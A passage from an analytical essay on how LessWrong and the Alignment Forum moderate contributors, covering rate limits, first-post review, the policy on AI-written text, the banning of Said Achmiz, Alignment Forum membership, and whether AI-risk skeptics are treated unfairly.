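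Another user said they had waited seven days to join the same discussion after criticizing a long post and then defending their use of AI to write the criticism. They suspected that one powerful voter was responsible. Habryka checked and found that more than one person had downvoted the comments, but he thought it was "quite bad" for a single exchange to lead to such a harsh limit. Under the 2025 list, the weekly limit could apply to this user only if their total karma was negative.

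### The April 2024 wave

In spring 2024 the moderators tried a different rule. The software flagged people who had received about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, counting only downvotes on comments from roughly the past year that had negative scores. Two moderators, Habryka and kave, reviewed each case and imposed limits on about 60 percent of the people flagged.

So the moderators thought the rule had picked out the wrong person in about two cases out of five. kave said it didn't have "an amazing track record so far". The rule also gave a special role to established users, whose opinions about AI may differ from the rest of the site's. Someone who often posts unpopular comments could easily collect five of their downvotes in a year. The review was the main protection for anyone those users disliked for their views.

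The affected users didn't know any of this. When someone tries to comment, the software displays an explanation of any automatic limit, but it displayed none for limits that moderators had set by hand. kave agreed that the team should probably have provided one.

One of them was Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter who was skeptical of the pessimistic view and had already received a limit in April 2023. By then Monroe had written nearly 900 comments and earned nearly 1,000 karma, which the moderators considered low for that many comments. They had said in private messages that most readers didn't seem to find the comments helpful enough. Monroe denied receiving a proper warning and asked which comments had caused the new limit. When Habryka published some of the earlier messages, Monroe called them "astonishingly vague", but another user who had asked to see the evidence said it was convincing.

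On April 4, Monroe published a list of the people under limits and tried to work out what they had in common. The list didn't support Monroe's initial suspicion, which was that moderators were punishing people for their views on AI because the site's owners were pessimists. Of about 15 people whose records Monroe described, four held what Monroe called the "doomer" view, and only one had clearly lost karma for arguing against it. Some of the others had written about different subjects, including one who had defended religion. In several cases Monroe could find no explanation. Three of the people averaged more than 2 karma per comment, which is respectable by the site's standards.

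Some of the limits had ordinary explanations. One user, whose access was limited for only a day, blamed a fight with somebody. Another blamed a bad April Fools' joke about giving up on humanity's long-term future, apologized, and didn't contest the limit. A third had posted many things that read like advertisements, according to another user. Habryka said he felt good overall about limiting everyone on the list.

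Monroe's list is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the moderators limited only skeptics. Counting Monroe, it contains two skeptics and four pessimists. It can't show whether moderators treated the two sides equally, because it leaves out the users who weren't limited. If the site had 200 active skeptics and 400 active pessimists, moderators limited 1 percent of each group. If it had only 40 active skeptics and the same number of pessimists, they limited 5 percent of the skeptics and 1 percent of the pessimists. The numbers are also so small that reclassifying one person would change the result considerably.

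Monroe also judged the views of people on the list by skimming their comments, and gave no opinion about most of those people. Monroe left out several people with negative total karma because the reason for their limits seemed obvious, although biased voters would have hurt those people most. Even a complete list would not show whether the skeptics' comments were worse than other people's.

The moderators could answer part of the question from their records of whom the rule flagged and whom they then spared. If they limited flagged skeptics more often than flagged pessimists with similar comments, that would suggest bias in their review. If skeptics were more likely than pessimists to be flagged for comments of similar quality, the cause would be the senior users' votes.

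LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, an index of posts about how the site is run, lists Monroe's complaint at 63 points with 83 comments, though one of the people it discussed had expected it to end up with a negative score. LessWrong's users were evidently willing to give attention to an attack on the moderators by someone the moderators had just restricted.

### People who stop writing

A limit can keep someone from contributing even after it ends. Monroe noticed that many limited users never wrote the 20 further comments needed to push one heavily downvoted comment out of the window. Another user had taken part in a similar discussion a year earlier, received a limit and stopped contributing. This user believed that limits drove away anyone even slightly outside a narrow range of views, and that better conversations were now happening elsewhere. The person who had waited seven days was also thinking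 of leaving.

These accounts come from people angry enough to complain. Some of those who left may have been people the site was better off without, as the moderators would expect. But if limits drive out the blunter skeptics, the scores of the remaining skeptical posts can be misleadingly high, as they can when skeptics censor themselves.

The rules may also affect people who never receive a limit. During the earlier discussion, one user said they were much less eager to make an unpopular argument knowing they could lose the use of the site for it. Habryka thought very few people were under automatic limits. He agreed that a rare penalty could still discourage many others, but thought this was less likely when the penalty was fairly minor. Reading the thresholds also made one user more reluctant to strongly downvote anything except spam, trolling and the worst nonsense.

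The moderators defend the limits by saying that the alternatives were worse. Bans had led to bitter disputes and were hard to reverse, whereas a limited user could still complain in public, as Monroe did. One user worried more about limits than bans because a ban is visible, while a limit changes how much readers hear from each side without their noticing. This seems right about the limits that moderators set by hand in 2024, since neither readers nor the limited users could see the reasons for them.

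As well as replacing some bans, limits let the moderators restrict people whom they would once have left alone. Before limits existed, the team accumulated a list of doubtful users, found a ban too harsh for most of them, and eventually approved them. Some of the people now restricted are presumably the dull or careless writers the team had in mind. Others may be the kind that Raemon worried about losing, whose comments are controversial or hard to evaluate but turn out to be good.

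By April 2024 the team had not published any measurement of the limits' effects. It had the impression that the automatic limits had made little difference, mainly because they were lenient. The sharp thresholds would make their effects fairly easy to test. A person with recent karma of 1 is limited to three comments a day, while someone with recent karma of 2, whose record is almost identical, has no such limit. Someone with access to the database could compare how many people in each group were still writing six months later, and whether skeptics were more likely than pessimists to have stopped.

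## Do moderators restrict people for their opinions or for how they argue?

Formulas do much of the filtering on LessWrong, but people make some of the decisions that matter most to a newcomer. Staff choose which first posts to publish, whom to limit manually and whom to ban. Established authors can also ban people from commenting on the authors' posts. The moderators say they judge how people argue, not what they conclude. That distinction is hard to apply when a critic objects to how people argue on LessWrong.

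### How staff judge a first post

A team member reads each newcomer's first post or comment before anyone else can see it. In *LW moderation: my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator ranked contributions by quality, with spam at level 0, anything written by a human at level 1, and anything earnest or reasonably well written at level 2. Until then, the moderators had published everything at level 2 or above, though they often downvoted the worst of it. The moderator thought the minimum could reasonably be set anywhere from level 3 to level 5, depending on how many new people were arriving.

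A higher bar also means rejecting more good posts, and normally nobody would find out. So that spring the team began listing the posts and comments it rejects in a public log, usually with a reason, as it announced in *Rejected Content Section* (2023). Anyone can check the log for signs of unfairness. An author who disagrees with a rejection can message the team or complain in an open thread.

Moderators choose from a list of standard reasons for rejecting a post, and three are relevant to critics of the pessimistic view: the post contains "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", ignores earlier discussion that most readers already know, or lacks "rationality basics". These basics include defining terms clearly, focusing on predictions and expressing uncertainty, preferably in numbers. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* also lists understanding them, as the Sequences teach them, among the things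 that get a first post approved.

One user who looked through the log soon after it opened found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky, a person who heard voices at night and a lot of mediocre fiction about AI. The user respected the moderators more afterward. This is one reader's impression, but few journals would let an outsider see such a log.

The log can't include posts that people decided not to submit. Before newcomers write anything, the site tells them that a first post is a bit like a university application. One user said this warning would have made them put off posting for too long and throw away several ideas. Raemon shared the worry, because the people who take such warnings most seriously may be the ones who would have written something good. After a week, though, the warning had not obviously reduced how many people submitted posts.

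### The tightening of April 2023

When the LessWrong team tightened its rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, it observed that many new users were more interested in AI than in standards of discussion. It told them that LessWrong treats some questions as more "settled" than the rest of the internet does, and that it expected them to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences. The site's core readings run to more than half a million words, although the team suggested starting with a selection. The team also planned to require somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before anyone could vote, which would stop a crowd of new skeptics from voting each other up.

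Within weeks the moderators were rejecting about nine comments from newcomers a day. Only two or three a day met the standard.

The higher standard for writing about AI came with a reading list. A moderator recommended that newcomers, before writing, learn about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would still have similar reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. The moderator also recommended Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and a response by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of it. The moderator advised anyone whose post fell short to read for about 16 hours, think about one small question for about four, and try again, and was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused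 and wouldn't do the work.

The same moderator drafted advice for newcomers calling LessWrong a doomsday cult. The moderator conceded that this was fairly reasonable to believe after reading one alarming article, but the moderators had already received many such posts and wanted newcomers to answer the actual arguments. The moderator would be "fairly excited" to see someone examine particular claims in "AGI Ruin" and disprove them. In the same draft, the moderator also complained about posts arguing that alignment was doomed. The moderator did not strongly disagree with those posts but thought that most of them argued the case badly.

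Although the standard applies to careless pessimists too, it probably deters skeptics more. A newcomer who has just become frightened of AI may be glad to spend 20 hours reading about it, while someone who suspects the subject is nonsense has much less reason to and will more often give up. The moderators could therefore apply the rule fairly and still end up with fewer skeptics. A skeptic who hasn't read the arguments is unlikely to refute them, though.

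The team knew that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and called groupthink an obvious hazard. One user asked it to make clear that newcomers could challenge the site's basic assumptions, as long as they didn't repeat an objection that regular users had spent hundreds of hours answering. Another thought that someone with a good new argument shouldn't have to acknowledge the earlier discussion at all. The second rule seems better for outsiders, who may know something the regular users don't even if they haven't read that discussion.

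### AI-written text

Newcomers now also have to convince the moderators that they wrote their posts themselves. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025) allowed established users to write with the help of a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, if they vouched for everything in the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical chatbot style. First-time writers may not use any AI-written text.

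The team revised the policy in March 2026 and admitted in *New LessWrong Editor!* (2026) that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labeled block. Software scores the rest of the text and automatically rejects the post if that text looks too much like a model's work, whoever the author is. Authors may still use a model for research and light editing. A new user's post will probably still be rejected if it consists mostly of labeled blocks.

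The policy on text written by language models applies regardless of a writer's opinion of AI risk. The team's main reason is that readers want to know what a person believes, and a model may add claims that the author never considered. But the policy does make things harder for outsiders. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member who looked through the rejected posts was surprised at how many the moderators had refused because they judged or suspected that a model wrote them. A user who opposed the 2026 version pointed out that models help people who aren't fluent in English.

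Well-known authors have an easier time getting a ruling. Neel Nanda, a prominent AI safety researcher, dictates drafts, has a model rework them in his own style and then edits the result. He feared that the policy would force him to label several of his most popular posts. Habryka and a colleague looked at four of them and said they didn't need labels. The detection software had given all four a score of zero, so an unknown author could have published them too, but would have had to guess beforehand whether they needed labels. Habryka said, though, that anyone could ask the moderators to check a heavily edited post before publishing it.

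The social science archive SocArXiv responded more bluntly to the surge in writing about AI. Its director reported that it turned away papers on AI models and the future of AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, except for some empirical research on AI in society (Cohen, 2026). LessWrong could hardly do the same, since AI is now its main subject.

### What Habryka says he judges

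Habryka set out his principles in April 2024, in a reply to Gerald Monroe's complaint about rate limits that moderators had imposed by hand. He said he paid little attention to whether people were sincerely trying. He looked at how their comments affected the quality of discussion, and he was willing to limit someone whose comments were harmless but dull, because such comments made good ones harder to find.

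He also said that he tried "really hard to not build an ideological echo chamber". He believed he set a substantially higher bar for restricting people who disagreed with him than for restricting people who agreed. But he felt free to judge the methods and principles people used to reach their conclusions, because he thought his job was to protect the way of reasoning that LessWrong was founded on. He wanted users to complain if they saw moderators punishing an opinion that somebody had reached by sane methods.

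Two of Habryka's other views make it harder to complain effectively. He thinks he owes established users an explanation and a chance to change his mind, but owes new users relatively little, and outsiders who come to attack the pessimistic view are almost always new users. He has also found that detailed feedback seldom improves people's writing after the first attempt or two, unless they are young or still learning English. The public log helps people whose first post the moderators reject, but not people they restrict a month later.

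He also prefers individual judgment to fixed rules. In his experience, people respond to a clear rule by going up to its limit, so the moderators decide each case and use past decisions as a guide, as judges do with case law. This lets them deal with someone who is clever at staying within the rules. It also means a person who suspects bias usually can't point to a rule the moderators have broken.

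Habryka may well be right about his own intentions. But a moderator who is confident that AI is dangerous will look harder for mistakes in an argument that it is safe, as a voter will, and will see any mistake as a fault in how the person argued. Resolving to be generous to opponents helps only if the moderator can tell when this is happening.

### Can a critic of the method pass?

Moderating by method rather than opinion works well for many skeptics. Someone who accepts everything in the Sequences could still estimate a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and write a post explaining where "AGI Ruin" goes wrong. A moderator who follows Habryka's principles would have no reason to reject it.

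The distinction between people's opinions and how they argue is hard to apply to critics whose opinions are about method. A critic who thinks that putting a probability on an unprecedented event is false precision will decline to express uncertainty in numbers, and a moderator could honestly tick the box for missing rationality basics. The same would be true of someone who thought that long chains of reasoning about imaginary machines were worthless as evidence. Judging how these critics argue therefore also means judging their opinions. Yudkowsky can tell people to stop asking for "p(doom)" because readers trust that he understands probability, but a stranger who raises a similar objection may seem not to have done the reading.

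The team argues in its defense that every serious forum has some test of this kind. In the April 2023 announcement, it compared LessWrong to a university, where students learn, professors do research and not everybody gets in. A medical journal would turn down an author who saw no point in controlled trials, and few people would call that censorship. If users had to defend the idea of probability in every discussion, they would never get to harder questions.

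This is a good reply to critics who don't know the method, but not to those who know it and reject it. The announcement said it was "pretty important to be able to question all your basic assumptions", as long as the critic understood why people held them. A well-read opponent can meet that standard. But the draft notice for people whose posts the team had rejected described LessWrong as a place for users "who are on board with a shared philosophy", which excludes anyone who rejects that philosophy, however well they understand it.

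The comparison with journals also leaves out the competition between them. A researcher whose approach offends one journal can try another whose editors share it. LessWrong has one small team applying principles that come largely from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is also the most famous pessimist about AI. A critic might reasonably suspect that Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from his way of reasoning. To argue this on LessWrong, the critic must first show the moderators a command of that way of reasoning. Outsiders can do this, but few will bother.

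### Authors who ban their critics

Authors have been able to moderate the comments on their own posts since early 2018, when the team introduced the feature in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. An author needs 50 karma to ban someone from commenting on their personal blogposts, and 2,000 to do so on their frontpage posts. The banned person can still write elsewhere on the site.

Raemon defended this power even when an author uses it only because a commenter is annoying. Raemon argued that authors need to enjoy the site to keep writing, and that many commenters are unbearable to one person but harmless to everyone else. Raemon admitted that having to write a separate post is somewhat inconvenient for a critic. Raemon was more worried about posts that try to change the rules of discussion for everybody, and leaned toward requiring their authors to let everyone comment. In one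 case, an author published a guide to the basics of good discussion while blocking one of the people likely to object to it.

Authors can ban commenters from their posts whatever opinions either side holds, but they need 2,000 karma to do this on frontpage posts, which matter most. A popular pessimist can therefore keep a persistent skeptic from commenting on a frontpage post, while a skeptic who has just joined doesn't yet have that power.

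### The banning of Said Achmiz

The longest fight over moderation on LessWrong concerned Said Achmiz, who had used the site since 2010 and had earned about 13,500 karma by 2023. He ran both GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong, and a website that hosts the Sequences. The moderators said people complained about him more than about any other user. He typically asked an author to define a term or give an example, and if the answer didn't satisfy him, he said so and kept going.

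Moderators warned Said Achmiz in 2017, and again officially in 2018, because they thought he demanded a lot of explanation from other people and offered little in return. In April 2023 he fell into a bitter dispute with Duncan Sabien, a popular author who wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations quickly. The team suspended both men while it negotiated with them, then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. *Moderation notes re recent Said/Duncan threads*, which announced the suspensions, drew 560 comments. Habryka had suggested paying Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to change how he commented, since the argument was already taking up weeks of staff time.

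The final quarrel began in 2025, when an author banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz complained on his own page, where, according to Habryka, Achmiz and others called the author a coward. Habryka then banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025).

Habryka's main complaint was that Achmiz implied it was shameful for authors not to answer him, then denied implying it when anyone objected. Habryka guessed that a good answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment, so a persistent critic can wear out any author, however good the work. Ignoring the questions didn't help, because other readers would take silence as an admission. Downvotes didn't help either, because few people vote deep in a long argument. Habryka suspected that a handful of very active users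 decided the scores there, but he wasn't sure and hadn't checked the voting records.

Habryka recognized that LessWrong might lose something, since many users credited Achmiz with keeping it from becoming like LinkedIn, where people praise each other and keep their doubts private. He said he also wanted to avoid that, but was more afraid of a culture of sneering, in which critics disparage things without quite saying what is wrong with them.

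There was no appeal. Habryka considered asking independent judges to decide such cases, but thought that committees did careless work and mainly made decisions harder to attack. Users who disagreed could leave, complain, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace Habryka. Achmiz replied that the announcement treated him as a pupil who had failed to learn, when he simply disagreed with the moderators about how a forum should work.

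### Less criticism or better criticism?

Wei Dai, a respected longtime user, predicted that LessWrong would "just get less criticism not better criticism". A critic who debunks a post gets little credit because readers soon forget both the post and the comment, but a critic who is wrong looks foolish for as long as the post stays popular. Even a lazy question has some value, since it shows that somebody read the post and found nothing worse. Another user, replying to *Banning Said Achmiz*, called the ban a critical step backwards for the site.

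Habryka disagreed. He said he was more willing to write criticism when he didn't expect a long, exhausting argument, and that other frequent critics had told him the same. He thought the way to get more criticism was to reward good criticism. One user listed their own critical comments that had earned karma, a bounty offer or a thoughtful reply, and said the ban would hardly affect their behavior. Another had found Achmiz's way of arguing annoying a few times but had also seen him make obvious, useful points that nobody else had made.

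Habryka also claimed that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, checked this claim for *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (Davis, 2026), an 18,000-word attack on the ban. Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and several other authors had said they found him unpleasant. But Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers Habryka had named, told Davis he couldn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had changed from negative to positive. Habryka replied that he was remembering old conversations with both men, and Alexander said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Habryka added that he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

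There is good evidence that Achmiz put some authors off, but not that he drove away large numbers of the best ones. Davis also has a strong point about the remedy, since eight users had already banned Achmiz from their own posts and anyone else with enough karma could have done the same. Habryka answered that Achmiz punished authors for these bans by criticizing them elsewhere on the site, and had resumed doing so after his 2023 limit ended. Newcomers did need some protection, because they don't have the karma to ban anyone from a frontpage post and don't know whom to avoid.

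Davis doubts that the moderators really object to style. Habryka had said that he could handle open disdain better than veiled disdain. Yet when Davis openly accused people of "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned in other discussions. Davis concluded that the moderators judge an insult by its target. Habryka had written that LessWrong's culture depends partly on what people are rude about, and that steering this was one of his jobs. If so, moderators might tolerate a user's contempt for an outside skeptic more readily than the skeptic's contempt for the community, although Davis gives no example of that.

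The moderators tolerate a good deal of contempt for themselves. Davis's essay declaring "extreme disdain" for the whole moderation team appeared on LessWrong and earned about 70 points. Habryka did unlist one user's question about which authors Achmiz had driven away, and moved it into the comments on his own announcement, because he didn't want to argue the case again in one post after another.

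The exchange that Davis analyzes most closely was about an essay on how to explain things. Achmiz first put two of the essay's remarks about teaching side by side and added only "Hm". He later disputed whether its account of yeast would enable anyone to make good cider. None of the disputes behind the ban was about optimism over AI, so the ban is no evidence that LessWrong removes people for doubting that AI will kill everyone.

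The case does matter to skeptics who argue as Achmiz did. Someone who thinks the argument for catastrophe is vague will naturally ask for definitions and examples, and will often find the answers inadequate. In his guidelines from the case, Habryka warned against asking many questions that the moderators consider unproductive, especially if the questions suggest that an author has done something wrong. He also said that he had put up with Achmiz for longer because Achmiz had built things that helped LessWrong's mission. A skeptic who thinks the mission is a mistake is unlikely to get the same patience.

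## Who may post on the Alignment Forum, and are skeptics among them?

LessWrong lets almost anyone start writing and then restricts the people whose contributions moderators or voters dislike. On the Alignment Forum, moderators instead pick a small group of members, and other people's work appears only if a member or an administrator approves it. This system can keep skeptics out without anyone punishing them.

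### How a post gets onto the forum

The LessWrong team, which also runs the Alignment Forum, set out the rules in *Welcome & FAQ!*, which it updated in August 2021. A post can reach the forum in three ways:

1. A member publishes it there. It appears at once, without review, and the software copies it to LessWrong.
2. A non-member publishes it on LessWrong, and a member or an administrator promotes it.
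3. A non-member submits it on the Alignment Forum itself. It goes up on LessWrong straight away, and the administrators promise to decide within three days whether to accept it for the forum.

The submission queue was new in August 2021. While administrators decide on a submission, they can see how LessWrong users react to the post. If they reject it, they must give the author at least one sentence of explanation. If a post is promoted, its author may reply to comments on it on the forum, even if they are not a member.

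The FAQ's figure of 50 to 100 members is more than five years old. The team wrote that working on alignment professionally was not enough for membership, "even if you are doing really great work", and that it was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see someone's work.

By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most contributors can't have been members. A name on a forum post therefore doesn't show that its author is a member, which matters when counting the forum's skeptics.

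The team knows that it will miss some good work. It wants researchers to trust that everything they find on the forum will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives".

### Members as curators

The bar for membership is high partly because members can promote other people's work, "kind of like a curator", as the team wrote in the FAQ, and the team wants people whose judgment it trusts. When the forum opened, Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the software would recommend people for membership if members often promoted their work and gave it a lot of karma. If members mostly promote arguments they already accept, new members will tend to agree with the old ones.

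Habryka said that a few users did almost all of the promoting. One member said in 2021 that they had occasionally promoted other people's comments but never anyone else's post. At one stage, ordinary members could promote comments but could only suggest posts for promotion, and eight people could move a non-member's post to the forum. They included Habryka and Ben Pace from the LessWrong team, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who have both worked at DeepMind, were also on the list. A moderator called Vaniver handled most of the suggestions and had the final say.

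That list came in reply to an author who wasn't a full member and thought the choice of posts looked haphazard. Someone had promoted the author's comparison of decision theories but not three other posts the author considered more relevant. The author wanted to know whether every moderator had read and rejected those three or nobody had noticed them. The team member thought the second was more likely, and one of the people who could promote posts admitted to using that power "pretty haphazardly".

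Inattention of this kind hurts a minority more than a majority. In a hypothetical group of eight curators, six are pessimists and two are skeptics, and each promotes only posts that convince them. A post needs just one curator to promote it to the forum. If each curator reads half of the posts on LessWrong, a skeptical post has a 75 percent chance of reaching at least one skeptic, and a pessimistic post has a 98 percent chance of reaching at least one pessimist. If each reads only a tenth of the posts, the chances fall to 19 and 47 percent. The skeptical post goes from being three-quarters as likely as the pessimistic one to get through to being two-fifths as likely, even though no curator has become more biased.

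Real curators don't have to agree with everything they promote. The team's rule of thumb is that a thought belongs on the forum if you would bring it up at a research workshop or with a colleague in your lab, and researchers often bring up ideas they think are wrong. Disagreement can even help a post get in, because the team treats a discussion among several members on LessWrong as a sign that the post is a good fit, and a critique can start one by prompting members to object. When a member writes a forum reply to a LessWrong comment, the software automatically moves the comment to the forum too. The team member who listed the eight curators thought most promoted comments had arrived this way. A skeptical comment that a member wants to rebut can therefore get in more easily than a sound one that members have nothing to add to.

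### A separate score

The forum also has its own karma. LessWrong shows two scores for a forum post, a main one that combines votes from both sites and a smaller one from Alignment Forum voters. The forum itself shows only the Alignment Forum score. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), the team said it wanted a score that would more closely represent what technical researchers thought.

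During the trial, LessWrong users could gain the right to vote on the forum without becoming full members. An administrator could tag a good enough comment as a forum comment, which let its author vote there and begin to earn forum karma. One LessWrong user hated the "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide their own lack of worth from them, but rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-purpose topics. Another imagined letting all users make their own version of LessWrong by choosing whose votes to count, with the Alignment Forum as one such version.

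The forum's separate set of voters could help or hurt a skeptic. Hostile LessWrong readers can downvote a post until few people see it on their own site, but neither they nor the post's admirers there can change its forum score. If researchers are less united than LessWrong's regular voters, a skeptical post should do relatively better on the forum. But so few people can vote there that a handful of opponents can have a large effect.

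### Getting in

The fullest account of how the moderators chose members is a moderator's answer in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*. The moderator said that for a while nobody had paid active attention to promoting work or adding members. The moderator planned to start doing so, mainly by reading people's comments on forum posts and asking "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it harder to say what made a comment good enough.

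A new member then asked why they had been admitted, because other people wanted to know and the new member couldn't tell them. The moderator had gone through old applications before a blogging day at MIRI's summer program for young researchers and approved three or four. People could expect to get in if members promoted their LessWrong comments, if they had done alignment work that the moderator recognized and thought was good, or if they attended an event whose participants the team thought should be members.

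None of these tests covers an applicant's beliefs about the risk, but they all favor people who are already close to the community. A professor with no friends in the field may never attend the right event, and is unlikely to spend months writing comments on LessWrong in the hope of being noticed.

Peter Hase, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He applied for membership of the Alignment Forum twice in 2020 and heard nothing, although he described his research the second time. In December his collaborator Owen Shen, who was already a member, asked a moderator he knew on Hase's behalf. The moderator suggested that they publish their work on LessWrong, and the team could then promote it to the forum. They saw no need for this because Shen could publish it on the forum directly. Hase applied a third time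 and again got no answer.

On April 9, 2021, Shen published *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (Hase and Shen, 2021), a long review of the field. Hase had started the project but couldn't reply to comments on the forum, so Shen had to answer readers and correct the typos. When they asked again whether Hase could join, a moderator said no, then said that nobody was in charge of admitting people and that the team would be too busy to look into it for a few weeks.

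Hase (2021), in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, complained that for at least six months the forum had been closed to anyone without a personal connection. He worried that it would look like "an old boys' club". He imagined telling other academics about a great forum for AI safety, then explaining that they could post there only by writing on a site about rationality and hoping that someone moved their work to the forum. He expected them to ask what rationality was.

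Habryka apologized and said the team normally answered messages within a day if people used the chat button on the site, which neither Hase nor Shen had thought of using. But he defended the forum's exclusiveness. The researchers the team consulted while planning the site had agreed almost unanimously that they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because nearly all open forums were so bad. He thought keeping it closed was "almost the full value-add for those researchers". The team kept applications as information for its occasional rounds of invitations, rather than as something to answer, and it almost never invited anyone without a long record of work that it thought was good. He also said that most people with posts on the forum weren't members.

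Hase then asked whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said the team had considered it and decided it wasn't, at least without more papers that were highly relevant or very strong references. He added that he might have a blind spot about interpretability, because he hadn't followed that literature closely. He had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and could imagine feeling "really silly" later for having turned Hase down.

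The two men also disagreed about what to compare the forum with. Habryka thought it was much easier to take part in than academic publishing because anyone could comment on the LessWrong copy of a post and get an answer, while journals usually had no comments. He compared membership to being a journal editor or sitting on a conference committee. Hase replied that anyone could at least submit a paper to a conference, and that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into one than to get his review onto the forum. Shah, who understood the site far better than most academics, agreed with Habryka after reading the discussion that the forum was more open to contributions than academia, but he hadn't realized until then that publishing on LessWrong counted as submitting to the forum.

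Hase had the stronger argument, because an indirect way in does little for people who don't know it exists, and several regular users of the forum said they hadn't known how it worked. One person who had helped design the system said the idea was to set a very high and therefore opaque standard for membership, but to make membership matter as little as possible. "Obviously this is not working very well at all," they concluded.

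Habryka was at first reluctant to add a submission queue. He thought people would spend dozens of hours on a post and resent having it rejected, and that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. Hase answered that even a one-sentence reason would be better than none. By August the team had introduced the queue, the three-day deadline and the one-sentence explanation. It also published every submission on LessWrong, accepted or not, so that nobody's work would be entirely wasted.

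Nothing suggests that the moderators ignored Hase because of his opinions. He was a sympathetic researcher, worked on a recognized safety problem and had a member as his co-author, but he still couldn't get an answer. An academic skeptic without those advantages could easily have had the same experience and mistaken it for hostility.

### Still open, still small

In 2023, during the argument over LessWrong's stricter moderation, Habryka said the founders had never meant the Alignment Forum to be the central place for all discussion of alignment. They had just wanted some public place to talk, at a time when practically everyone in the field had read the Sequences. The field had since grown, and he wished other researchers had somewhere else to go, which would give his team more freedom to shape a culture with shared background assumptions. He expected changes within months and said the team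 might rename the forum, start a broader one, or consider "just shutting down the AI Alignment Forum completely".

The forum still exists under its old name. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025), an appeal for about $2 million in donations for 2026, listed it among Lightcone's projects. But it has not had much attention. Readers of the FAQ have complained that its introductory reading list is out of date and contains nothing on interpretability. A member of the team agreed that the list needed updating and offered to use any paragraph someone sent in.

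*An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a philanthropically funded journal with an editorial board of respected alignment researchers. This more conventional outlet may suit academics like Hase better than the forum, although a skeptic would still need to convince editors from the same field. The people behind the journal evidently still give the forum some standing, because the announcement links to both the Google Scholar page and the Alignment Forum profile of Geoffrey Irving, an adviser to the journal and chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute.

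### Shah's "viewpoint X"

The best-known complaint about one-sidedness on the forum came from Rohin Shah, one of its most active participants. In 2019 he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, and had written *Value Learning*, a series of posts about how an AI system might learn what people want. He believed that a single way of thinking dominated the forum. When another user asked whether he saw this in the votes, the posts or the replies, he said he saw it in all three.

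He didn't want to call it the MIRI viewpoint, which wasn't quite accurate, so he called it "viewpoint X". He said he hadn't defined it precisely, but he associated it with five things:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI systems;
- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome to represent how much an agent wants it;
- the expectation that any idea should connect, by a series of logical steps, to a complete solution to AI safety;
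- an emphasis on exact precision over robustness to errors, as if safety were a scientific problem and not an engineering one;
- a "security mindset", the habit of looking for every way a system could fail, as a person guarding it against attackers would.

He disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and on utility functions, and found the other three reasonable in moderation.

His evidence about votes came from his own series. He had written the first two chapters to help people with viewpoint X see why anyone might hold the view he put across in the third. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the first two, as did the first chapter's posts about misspecification, the problem of giving an AI system a goal that doesn't match what people want. He then looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the forum and, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, classified them all as coming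 from viewpoint X. He couldn't really remember a comment from any other viewpoint.

The votes are weak evidence. People drop out of any long series, so a third chapter would probably get fewer votes even from readers who agreed with it. Dropout is a weaker explanation for the votes on the misspecification posts, unless they came late in their chapter, but there were few of those posts. Shah also did the classifying himself, with a definition he admitted was vague, and he couldn't see who had voted. When the other user pointed out that many MIRI researchers seemed to have moved away from demanding a logical path to a full solution, Shah agreed that their writings showed this but was unsure whether their votes did.

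The pattern in the posts is more striking, since even a rough classification should turn up a few exceptions if the posts are at all evenly mixed. But the pattern may reflect who wrote posts more than what readers would tolerate. MIRI had built the forum's predecessor, and the new site took over the old one's posts. On one day during the trial period, participants in MIRI's summer program published so many posts that a reader asked where they had all come from. The participants were writing up their ideas as an exercise, and the organizers hadn't expected so many of them to finish.

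Readers seem to have wanted more variety than Shah found. The team asked 34 early users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two. MIRI-style theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4, and machine learning research like that done at OpenAI and DeepMind averaged 4.2. The founders had also wanted variety, and had started the forum partly because its predecessor was built around a single approach. Other viewpoints were probably scarce more because few people wrote posts about them than because readers didn't want them, though the 34 users may not always have voted for the kinds of post they said they wanted.

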